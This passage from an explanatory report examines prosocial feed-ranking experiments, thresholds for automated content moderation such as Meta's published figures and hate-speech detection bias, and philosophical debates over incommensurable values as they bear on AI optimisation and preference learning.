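| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
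| All five, as reported | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

Polarisation did fall, but only slightly. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points from about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with two and a half years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. The evidence for the 1.5-point fall is weaker than the result for the overall index, because it meets only a one-in-ten standard of statistical significance, not the usual one-in-20.

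People also reported worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. The index of these experiences combines questions about meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and content that is bad for the world. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

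The paper's full title ends with "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement", but Stafford objects in *Another algorithm is possible* that engagement fell on two of the three platforms. The combined results for all three support the title somewhat better. Total time fell by about 0.19 minutes a day, which is again significant only at the 10% level, and the number of likes, shares and similar actions did not change significantly. But the total matters little to Facebook, which gains nothing when its users spend more time on X. Total time clearly fell among people who had hardly used X before the study.

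The reported time figures also need care. They are supposed to cover all five rankers, but on every platform they match the figures for the two *Uprank Bridging* rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the estimates for the five rankers is −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. These averages show the same pattern as the reported figures, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

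In Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray draws a more careful conclusion: nobody should assume that every platform is already on the Pareto frontier between what is good for business and what is good for society. X is the platform most likely to be off that frontier, since four of the five rankers appear to have increased time there. This is not quite proved, because the extension changed all three feeds at once, and the experiment cannot show whether the changes on X, which raised engagement, were also the ones that reduced polarisation. The title is therefore too strong, but the results do undermine the assumption that a less divisive feed must always reduce the time users spend on a platform.

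The experiment may also understate what a platform could achieve. It could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, or change what politicians and journalists post. The effects of doing either could be larger than those it measured, but this is still a prediction.

### Feeds that users weight for themselves

The researchers chose the rankers' aims without input from users. Two other projects let users set the weights. For *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues tested feeds in March and July 2025. The feeds were based on 19 values from a well-known psychological theory, including caring, tradition, pleasure and achievement. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program ranked posts by the weighted sum of their ratings.

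In the first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value that mattered to them. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. In the second, 250 people used sliders to weight the values themselves. Those who adjusted one value recognised their own feed 73% of the time, but those who adjusted several recognised theirs only 62% of the time, and people who could not tell their feed from X's had less control than the sliders appeared to offer.

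The feeds looked quite different from X's. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 values, the average correlation between the two orderings was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Pleasure and novelty were most prominent in the engagement feeds. Users' own weights gave the biggest boost to posts about the welfare of others, but also considerably boosted values such as independence and novelty. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues infer from the low correlation that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see, but the correlation alone cannot show this, because a random shuffle would also produce one near zero. The better evidence is that users' weights tended to match the values they had reported in a separate questionnaire, with a modest average correlation of 0.39.

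In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered a longer menu of 78 values. They interviewed 12 people and then gave 257 others either the full menu or a shorter one for a ten-minute session on X. With the full menu, 72% of people asked for more knowledge and informativeness, and over half asked for more usefulness and wisdom. About 43% wanted fewer spam posts, and the same share wanted less "collectivism", so users do not always choose what a researcher would call prosocial.

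The menu affected the answers. Everybody with the full menu saw the same five values first, including knowledge and collectivism. "Equality" had an average weight of 0.50 among people with a short menu that included it, but 0.07 among people with the full menu, perhaps because they could choose something more specific, such as tolerance or compassion. A designer who used these weights to measure how much people care about equality would get very different results from the two menus.

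### Is a better feed paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good without their agreement. A company that secretly reduced its users' political hostility would seem to be doing that. It would also be changing their attitudes through a hidden selection of content, which is what critics of engagement ranking complain about. A company able to make people like their opponents more could presumably use the same method to make them like a candidate more. Stray and colleagues accept that their work raises serious ethical and political questions. They say they aim to make conflict constructive, not to remove it, but somebody still has to decide which conflicts are constructive.

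In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, Brady answers that the diversified feed involves no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out how loudly people speak. This is true of its limit on very frequent posters. The claim is harder to defend for a feed that also makes toxic posts less likely to appear, because somebody has to define "toxic".

The more general reply is that no ranking is neutral. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that an engagement feed favours pleasure and novelty, and this tends to come at the expense of whatever the feed's objective function omits. A chronological feed favours people who post often. On this argument, since every feed promotes something, a company may as well promote something good.

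This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks that engagement ranking leaves users alone, but it does not show that all rankings are equally paternalistic. A person who picks a chronological feed gets a biased selection, but nobody has overruled them. The reply also fails to distinguish between two reasons for changing a feed. If less hostility mainly benefits the user, the charge of paternalism applies. If it mainly benefits other people, for instance by making political violence less likely, the company is restricting one person's preferences for the sake of others. That may be easier to justify, but it needs evidence of the benefit, and the Challenge found no effect on support for violence.

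User controls answer the charge of paternalism more directly, because the user decides. They serve autonomy as choice and, if people set them thoughtfully, autonomy as endorsement. They do less to address the worry about how preferences form, since earlier feeds have helped shape the tastes that guide how people set the sliders. Both value-weighting tools also reorder only posts that X's engagement program has already selected, so a user who asks for more wisdom can get it only from those posts.

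Controls also don't help people who never use them. About three quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default. Some surely preferred it, but a company that offers sliders still chooses the feed for everyone who doesn't adjust them. Existing controls give people little reason to try. One of Kolluri and colleagues' interviewees, for example, found that unwanted topics came back after a single wrong click.

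User controls also cannot guarantee the social benefits that the redesigned feeds aim for. Milli and colleagues' simulation suggests that many people would use them to see less of their political opponents. Members of the Challenge team are now building feeds that Bluesky users can choose. Making the feeds optional largely removes the paternalism, but the people most hostile to the other party may be the least likely to sign up.

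## How does automated moderation weigh free expression against harm?

Besides ranking posts, social media companies remove those that break their rules against things like threats, harassment and hate speech. Programs make many of these decisions. As the earlier example of abusive posts showed, lowering the threshold for removal means missing fewer posts that break the rules but wrongly removing more that don't. Where a company should set the threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

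### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rules, *c* the cost of a wrongful removal and *m* the cost of a miss. Removing the post does harm only if it was innocent, so the expected cost of removal is (1 − *p*)*c*. Leaving it up does harm only if it broke the rules, so the expected cost of that is *pm*. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pm*, which rearranges to

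*p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the company should remove whatever is more likely than not to break the rules. If a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9/10. Conversely, a company with a threshold of *t* acts as if a wrongful removal were *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a miss, which is 9 times at 0.9, 19 times at 0.95 and 99 times at 0.99. Small changes in a threshold near 1 therefore imply large changes in how much the company values speech.

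How bad it is to miss a violation, compared with wrongly removing a post, depends on the rule. If missing a credible threat of violence is 19 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the company should remove posts with at least a 0.05 probability of being such a threat, and accept that most of the posts it removes near that threshold are innocent. For mild insults, a threshold of 0.95 might be reasonable.

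The formula requires the true probability, which may differ from the program's score. In the invented example of 1,000 posts near the start of this report, only 25 of the 80 posts that scored between 0.5 and 0.8 were abusive. Those scores were too high, and a company that treated them as true probabilities would have removed many posts that were probably harmless.

### Meta raises its threshold

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its moderation thresholds in 2025 and has published some of the results. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* (2025) that filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff because Meta would catch less bad material but take down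 fewer innocent people's posts.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company said it had since halved its mistakes in the United States, partly by raising thresholds, but did not give the old or new levels. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that the reduction had reached more than 75% on a weekly basis.

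Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put global precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. In mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

Meta tracks the other kind of error through prevalence, which Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines as the estimated share of all content views that were views of violating content. For most kinds of violation it has reported little change. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception:

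| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| Spring 2025 | higher (no figure in the summary) | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Summer 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
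| Spring 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The late 2025 figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The reported share roughly tripled in eighteen months, and Meta attributed part of the rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes, which is the trade-off Zuckerberg announced. It is unclear how much of the rise that effort explains, because Meta gave a different reason almost every time. Bullying and harassment on Facebook also rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that both increases came as Meta was removing less.

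### What the published figures leave out

A company may make fewer mistakes only because it is removing fewer posts. If it removes 1,000 posts and 15% of them broke no rules, it makes 150 mistakes. If it removes 500 and the same share broke no rules, it makes 75, even though it is no better at telling which posts break the rules. Meta removed less content in many policy areas in early 2025, so its mistakes could have halved with a much smaller improvement in precision.

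Precision, for its part, is an average over everything the company removed, whereas the trade-off depends on the posts that only just cleared the threshold. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts:

| Posts removed | Share that broke the rules | Correct removals |
|---|---|---|
| 500 obvious cases | 98% | 490 |
| 300 likely cases | 90% | 270 |
| 200 just above the threshold | 75% | 150 |

Precision is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%, but the threshold is about 0.75, which means the company treats a wrongful removal as three times as bad as a miss. Someone who mistook the precision for the threshold would conclude that the company considers a wrongful removal ten times as bad. An outsider could learn far more about the company's priorities from the precision of the last row alone than from the average.

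The average also combines results for different rules, so a program that recognises nudity easily and hate speech badly could still have a precision of 91%. And a low error rate among posts can still mean many errors. Meta said in its third-quarter report that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced that quarter. If there were 200 billion pieces, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals.

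Prevalence counts views while precision counts posts, so dividing the change in one by the change in the other would not show how many extra misses Meta accepted for each wrongful removal it avoided. The new training and labelling in 2025 also altered which sampled posts reviewers counted as violations, and in March 2026 Meta said its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. Any difference in prevalence between late 2025 and spring 2026 may therefore be partly due to changes in how it was measured.

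Meta also changed its rules in January 2025, dropping several restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers judge a sample of removed posts against Meta's own policies, and they judge prevalence the same way. Removing a post that broke only the dropped rules therefore became a mistake, and leaving it up no longer counted as a miss. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the new rules selectively allowed more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. If users now see more of that speech, Meta's prevalence figures will not show the increase.

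### What a better classifier changes

A more accurate program can reduce both errors at once, and some evidence suggests Meta has done this. Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in spring 2026, and overall precision did not fall. Meta credits the drop in nudity to large language models. In one earlier test, the latest models were better than both Meta's existing programs and its human reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

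Hate speech is harder, as Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) found in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022, and three trained native speakers labelled each one according to Twitter's rules. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had been hardly more likely to remove them than ordinary tweets.

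The researchers then tested whether programs could have done better. No threshold caught a high share of hateful tweets with high precision. GPT-5.1, a leading language model when they tested it, caught many hateful tweets only by flagging large numbers of non-hateful ones. Most of the other programs' false alarms were rude or aggressive tweets that didn't attack a protected group, and some were tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it.

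Much of the difficulty arises because hate speech is rare. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and about half of those, or 0.15% of all tweets, were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A company that removed everything in that top 3.2% would remove roughly 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one and still miss about half the hateful tweets.

The same ranking is much more useful for deciding what people should check. Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 9, a miss as a loss of 1, and a human check, which is always correct, as a loss of 0.3. Checking then has the lowest expected loss for any post with a probability between 0.3 and about 0.97. The program can leave up posts below that range and remove those above it. Human review reduces both kinds of error, but the company has to pay for it, so money becomes a third objective alongside speech and safety.

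Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, in which moderators prioritised tweets that were both likely to be hateful and already attracting attention. With as many moderators as Twitter reported having, the system prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets, on average across six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's yearly revenue, well below the maximum fine of 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. Across all eight languages, the cost would have been 7.9%.

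They conclude that hate persists because of how companies spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their figures support this for English and German, where the cost is small compared with the fines. The conclusion is less convincing as a general claim, because their human annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful. Where careful readers disagree, there is no settled answer for a more accurate program to learn, and the probability *p* depends on whose reading the company adopts. The annotators agreed more about extreme cases, so removing those involves less of a conflict. Even a perfect program would only enforce the rules it was given, and somebody would still have to decide whether those rules should prohibit insults aimed at immigrants.

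### Planning to be wrong

In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek describes an older approach, "posts-as-trumps", of deciding whether each post's author has a right to publish it. Companies have in practice moved to two other principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing speech against other interests and restricting it no more than those interests justify. Probability means accepting that some decisions will be wrong and choosing which errors to prefer. Douek thinks companies and governments should discuss these choices openly.

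Douek's case for the second principle rests on scale. In the last quarter of 2020, Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content, not counting spam and fake accounts. That is over a million a day, so even if 99% of those decisions had been right, more than 10,000 a day would have been wrong. Breaking up the large companies would spread the errors among more firms, but people would still post as much as before.

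When Facebook banned advertisements for medical masks in March 2020, its automated system blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals and let some scammers' advertisements through. Any enforcement of the ban would have produced some errors of both kinds. Critics treated each case as a failure, but Douek would rather ask how many volunteers Facebook should be willing to block to stop most of the scammers quickly.

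Automated moderation involves a trade-off between free expression and harm even when nobody disputes the harm. Cloudflare, an internet services company, offers its clients a tool that compares uploaded images with known images of child sexual abuse. A looser threshold for a match catches more altered copies but may overwhelm investigators with false reports. Cloudflare let each client set its own threshold.

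Leaving the threshold to the client can also be a way of avoiding responsibility. Mike Ananny's *Probably Speech, Maybe Free* (2019), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recounts how a civil liberties group tested Amazon's face recognition program and found it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the testers should have raised the threshold from the default of 80% to at least 95%.

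Like Douek, Ananny treats moderation as a matter of probabilities that companies choose and mostly conceal, but he is more concerned with who suffers from the errors. Companies model mistakes as a rate for the whole platform, even though particular people experience them. When Google said that its trusted flaggers, outside groups that report harmful videos, were right more than 90% of the time, Ananny asked who lives with the other 10%. He suggests that groups under attack should perhaps not have to endure any of these errors, and wonders about a "probability tax" on companies that distribute risk unacceptably.

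The main objection to the expected-cost rule is that it adds up gains and losses across different people. A volunteer whose advertisement Facebook wrongly blocked gains nothing from most other decisions being right. Douek replies that no legal system guarantees everyone a correct decision, and that courts also distribute errors when they set a burden of proof. American free speech law allows errors mostly on one side, because it tolerates almost no wrongful restriction. This is equivalent to making *c* very large in the formula, and a platform that did the same would fill up with spam.

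That answers anyone who demands a system without errors, but it doesn't compensate the volunteer. Victims of misses can make the same complaint, because someone who receives a threat that the program left up gains nothing from a good average either. The objection therefore supports compensating the people the system has wronged, but it does not by itself support a higher threshold.

Appeals are the obvious remedy, but scholars disagree about how much to rely on them. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors cannot govern a system whose most important decisions are made earlier, when the company designs it. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Kate Klonick replies that individual decisions are part of the system, and that treating individual review and systemic oversight as alternatives puts hard-won protections for users at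 risk. Klonick seems right that the two are compatible. An appeal can restore one volunteer's advertisement, and a count of successful appeals can reveal that the filter is blocking volunteers in general.

Appeals also affect the threshold. If quick appeals reduce the average harm of a wrongful removal from nine times that of a miss to three times, the formula lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.75, and the company should remove more posts. Better protection for speakers can thus justify more aggressive removal, which leaves people worse off if their removed posts were urgent, such as an announcement of a protest that same evening.

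Douek also worries that companies will excuse their mistakes by saying that some error is inevitable. In August 2020 Facebook left up a militia group's event page that asked people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Zuckerberg called this an operational mistake. It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all event reports that day. A company can defend its error rate only if outsiders know enough to distinguish unavoidable errors from those caused by a badly run system.

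### Who bears the errors

The formula gives the same total whether wrongful removals fall on people at random or always on the same group, and they often fall unevenly. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English were more strongly correlated with hate speech labels than features of what they called White-aligned English. A program that learns this pattern will give higher scores to harmless posts in the dialect.

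Applying the same threshold to everyone then gives different speakers' speech different weights. Suppose a company removes posts that score above 0.9. Just above that score, 90% of posts in standard English break the rules, but only 60% of posts in the dialect do. The company is treating a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as a missed violation for the first group, but only 1.5 times as bad for the second. It may not know that it gives the second group's speech a sixth of the weight.

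More recent evidence suggests the problem persists in commercial products. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged posts that argued against hate, slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. But they missed hate speech that used coded language instead of slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

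Programs therefore remove some groups' posts too readily and also leave up attacks on those groups. Changing the threshold for removal cannot fix both problems, because a higher one would spare more reclaimed slurs but let through more coded hate, and a lower one would do the opposite. The program needs to get better at telling the two apart.

Differences between languages are larger still. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, programs were particularly poor at detecting hate in non-European languages. In the simulation, Twitter's reported numbers of human moderators meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result. Meta's precision figure is a single global average for each platform, so it could stay at 91% while speakers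 of a less common language had a much worse experience.

A company could try to train a moderation program on one language and use it for another. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber tested this across 14 languages in *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) and found that it worked much better for some pairs than for others. Of the factors they measured, similarity between the two languages best predicted success. Progress in English may therefore do least for people whose languages resemble neither English nor any other language with plenty of training data.

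Collecting data from native speakers helps, but it leaves out people who mix languages. Many people in multilingual societies switch between languages, such as Hindi and English, in a single message, or write one language in the script of another. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that most safety evaluations contain no such text, so a company that relies on them cannot know how often it silences these people or fails to protect them.

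## Can different values be compared on one scale?

A company can always assign a number to how bad a wrongful removal is compared with a missed violation, but there may be no correct number. Some philosophers argue that sometimes neither of two options is better, yet they are not equally good. If they are right, a system that ranks every pair of options will sometimes impose a ranking where none exists.

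### From plural values to incommensurable options

In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that if people agreed about the ends of life, only technical questions about means would remain. But people disagree about ends, and Berlin found no evidence in ordinary experience that all good things are compatible. People must choose between "ends equally ultimate, and claims equally absolute", sacrificing some to realise others. Philosophers call this position value pluralism. Berlin also rejected the idea that all values could be graded on one scale, because it would reduce moral decisions to calculation.

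Conflict between values does not by itself rule out a common scale. A person with £20 may have to choose between a book and a meal and still know exactly what each is worth to them. Even if no single weight is correct, some weights can still be better than others. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) takes Berlin to mean that there are no correct weights, and concludes that moderating content by a weighted sum is philosophically indefensible. But a company that left up death threats to avoid removing one rude joke would be using the wrong weights by any reasonable standard.

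The legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied incommensurability to options instead of values. In 1986 he called two options incommensurable if it is false that "either one is better than the other or they are of equal value" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*). In his example, a person could be equally successful as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, but neither career seems better and the two don't seem equally good.

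Plural values do not always produce incommensurable options. Ruth Chang, a philosopher of law at Oxford, points out in *Hard Choices* (2017) that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement obviously adds more. In the same way, privacy and free expression can be separate values while one social network is plainly better than another overall. (Chang uses "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit. The word has Raz's meaning here.)

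Two options are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them. Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, which makes sense if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways to compare things. The newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the two terms, because there may be other ways to compare things.

Raz took people's refusal to compare some things as evidence that those things are incommensurable. For example, most people would refuse to give up a friend for money and would be indignant at the suggestion. Chang disputes Raz's account of such cases in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*. Refusal is weak evidence, because someone who thought a friend worth far more than any sum on offer would also refuse. Likewise, a user who will not sell their private messages at any price may be ranking privacy above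 money.

### The small-improvement argument

A better test uses a slight change to one option. Suppose a company is comparing two designs for a social network solely on which would be the better place for people to talk. The Private design shows posts only to people the author has chosen and deletes them after a month. The Open design lets anyone find and answer any post, so a stranger can reach a large audience. Removing location data from photos in the Private design gives a slightly better version, Private+.

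Applied to these designs, the argument in *Hard Choices* runs as follows:

1. Private is neither better nor worse than Open.
2. Private+ is better than Private.
3. Private+ is not better than Open.
4. If Private and Open were equally good, anything better than Private would also be better than Open. Private+ is better than Private but not better than Open, so Private and Open are not equally good.
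5. Therefore Private is not better than Open, worse than it or equally good.

No single score can reproduce these judgements. If neither Private nor Open is better, they must have the same score. Private+ must score higher than Private, so it must also score higher than Open, which contradicts the third premise.

Few people would deny that Private+ is better than Private, and the fourth step needs only the principle that equally good things are interchangeable in comparisons. The dispute is therefore about the claims that neither Private nor Private+ is better than Open. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people make such judgements, but they could all be making the same mistake.

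### Is one of them better after all?

Epistemicists hold that one design may be better than the other, or the two may be exactly equal, but we do not know which. This view explains the same judgements without a gap in the ranking. Suppose the company's best guess is that Private and Open are equally good, but it could be wrong by up to 10 points either way. If removing location data makes Private+ 2 points better than Private, the company will be sure that Private+ is better than Private but unsure whether it is better than Open. On this view, the company should have said that it could not tell which design was better instead of saying that neither was.

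Chang replies with cases where ignorance is an unlikely explanation. If the question is which dessert tastes better to you now, your own judgement settles it. You might taste lemon sorbet and apple pie and find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier after whipped cream has improved the pie. Someone choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches could judge the same way. Chang says that if the improvement is too small to notice, the example can use a bigger one.

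This answer only partly succeeds. A person may compare pie with and without cream very precisely but compare pie and sorbet only roughly, so they could notice that cream improves the pie and still be unsure whether they prefer it to sorbet. Personal taste also can't settle which social network would be better for millions of people. For cases like that, Chang argues that people need only practical certainty, the degree of confidence that justifies acting. For example, someone who is fairly sure they turned off the kitchen lights need not go home to check. But Chang adds that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, as it is in many of the decisions that designers worry about.

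*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. The choice would apparently remain hard even if he could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. An epistemicist can answer that the student would still not know how much each consideration counts. If there is a correct weight, research might in principle find it, though it is hard to say what that research would measure.

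The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation, that the comparison is vague. Like "bald", the phrase "a better place to talk" has several reasonable precise meanings. Private is better on some of them and Open on others. On this account, it is indeterminate whether one design is better than the other, so it is not true that neither is.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang objects to Broome's account, arguing that a person may always settle a vague matter arbitrarily, by choosing one precise meaning or flipping a coin, whereas the relation between the options in a hard choice never makes a coin flip permissible. Both claims are doubtful. Whether a post counts as a threat can be vague, but its author could reasonably complain if a moderator flipped a coin. Wang sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, which may be a hard choice. The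 objection therefore does not refute Broome's account. In practice, that account gives a designer much the same advice as Chang's, because on both views a range of weights may be defensible and none is uniquely correct.

### Chang's fourth relation

If Private is neither better nor worse than Open, nor equally good, the two might be incomparable. Boot (2009) asks what reason there could then be for choosing one over the other. Raz argued that a person's wants can make the choice rational. Someone who can have a pear or a banana, and wants the pear, may rationally take it even if the fruits are incomparable. In *Hard Choices*, Chang replies that the want cannot justify the choice if it is irrelevant, and that if it is relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, which would have made the pear better.

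Chang also notes that people reason about careers and places to live, and sometimes conclude that they have most reason to choose one option, which would be strange if the options could not be compared. Chang proposes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Lemon sorbet and apple pie taste different, so the difference between them is not zero, as it would be between two identical bowls of sorbet, but it does not favour either dessert, as it would favour sorbet over a saucer of mud. Chang thinks parity seems puzzling only because people assume that values work like weights and lengths, which can only be more, less or equal.

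*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) adds a "chaining" argument for comparability. A version of the Private design that crashes every few minutes would clearly be worse than Open, so the two are comparable. A series of tiny improvements could turn that version into Private. If no tiny improvement can make comparable options incomparable, Private and Open must be comparable too. The weakness is that reasoning by tiny steps can lead to false conclusions. For example, removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

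The case against incomparability is stronger than the case for parity. People seem to compare careers when they choose between them, which is evidence against incomparability. But a vague comparison could explain this as well as parity could, as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

### Money pumps

A practical objection is that anyone who leaves some options unranked can be exploited. Suppose the company owns the rights to Private+. A rival offers Open in exchange, and the company, which has no preference between the two, agrees. The rival then offers Private in exchange for Open, and the company agrees for the same reason. It now has a design that it considers worse than the one it started with. It would pay something to get Private+ back, and the rival could then repeat the process, which decision theorists call a money pump.

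The company can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Having given up Private+, it would refuse to exchange Open for Private, without having to decide that Open is better. Under this rule, the company's choices depend on its history, so another company with the same values that had Open from the start could accept Private. People often take account of what they have given up, and here doing so prevents a loss, though some people find it irrational for the two companies to choose differently when they face the same options.

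Even if the rule failed, the money pump would show only that a complete ranking is useful, not that it is true. A company could protect itself from the rival by ranking the designs alphabetically, but it would not learn from that ranking which design was the better place to talk.

### Does every choice imply a weight?

Another reply is that the dispute makes no practical difference, because the company has to release one of the designs, and its choice will reveal how it weighs the values against each other. *Ethics2vec* (2025) applies this idea to automated systems. It assumes that a system's strategy is the best one for some weighted sum of its criteria, and infers the system's hidden values from that.

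Suppose the designs have these invented scores for privacy and openness:

| Design | Privacy | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| Private | 80 | 40 |
| Private+ | 82 | 40 |
| Open | 40 | 80 |
| Open+ | 40 | 82 |

Let *w* be the weight on openness and 1 − *w* the weight on privacy. If a company chooses Open over Private+, an observer will infer that *w* is at least 0.512. If it chooses Private over Open+ a month later, the observer will infer that *w* is at most 0.488. No weight fits both choices, so the company seems confused or to have changed its mind. But if the designs are on a par, both choices were reasonable and neither revealed a weight.

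Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point with the example of Alice, who picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. Standard theory allows us to infer from her choice that she thinks the pie is at least as good as the sorbet, but we cannot infer this if parity is possible.

To train a language model, developers ask people to compare two of its answers and say which is better, and a program learns to predict their choices. People usually cannot mark the answers as incomparable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that people forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to a machine learning from their choices, because they may choose at random and reverse the choice when asked again. The machine would then treat the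 lack of a preference as an error.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly against treating human preferences as the basis of alignment. According to Wang, it proposes aligning AI systems with the norms for particular social roles instead. Wang replies that this doesn't avoid the problem, because such norms can also lead to hard choices.

An implied weight is therefore not always a judgement of value, and some choices imply no weight at all. No weighted sum selects the compromise design B from the three voice assistants described earlier, so an observer who assumed that companies always maximise a weighted sum could not explain its release. Implied weights are still useful for holding a company to account. Users lose the same amount of privacy and are owed a justification whether the company judged that openness was worth the loss or chose by flipping a coin.

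### Why a single ranking hides hard choices

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that current AI agents cannot identify hard choices because their designers build them as optimisers. Scalarisation, which combines several objectives into a single score, cannot represent a pair of options where neither is better and the two are not equally good.

Keeping the objectives separate does not solve this problem, because the Pareto frontier does not distinguish options that are equally good from options that are incommensurable. If a shopper can have either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges, both bundles are on the frontier because each has more of one fruit. One shopper may like them equally, while another may find them incommensurable. The frontier also contains options that everyone can rank. Wang's deliberately extreme example is a choice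 between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If the objectives include cake, neither option is better on every objective, so both are on the frontier.

For Wang, this causes three problems:

- Developers cannot align a system with pluralist values, because they have no uniquely correct weights to give it.
- People may distrust a decision-maker that never finds anything hard, as they would distrust Sartre's student if he had chosen without difficulty.
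- Records of people's choices are an unreliable guide to their values, because they do not distinguish a preference from an arbitrary pick.

Wang suggests a possible solution, based on Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either. The system would contain several scoring models, each with a different permissible set of weights. If they all favoured one option, the system would prefer it. If they disagreed, it would label the choice hard. Here are the designs again, for weights on openness of 0.45 and 0.55:

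| Design | Score at 0.45 | Score at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 58 | 62 |
| Private | 62 | 58 |
| Private+ | 63.1 | 58.9 |
| Private with a privacy score of 90 | 67.5 | 62.5 |
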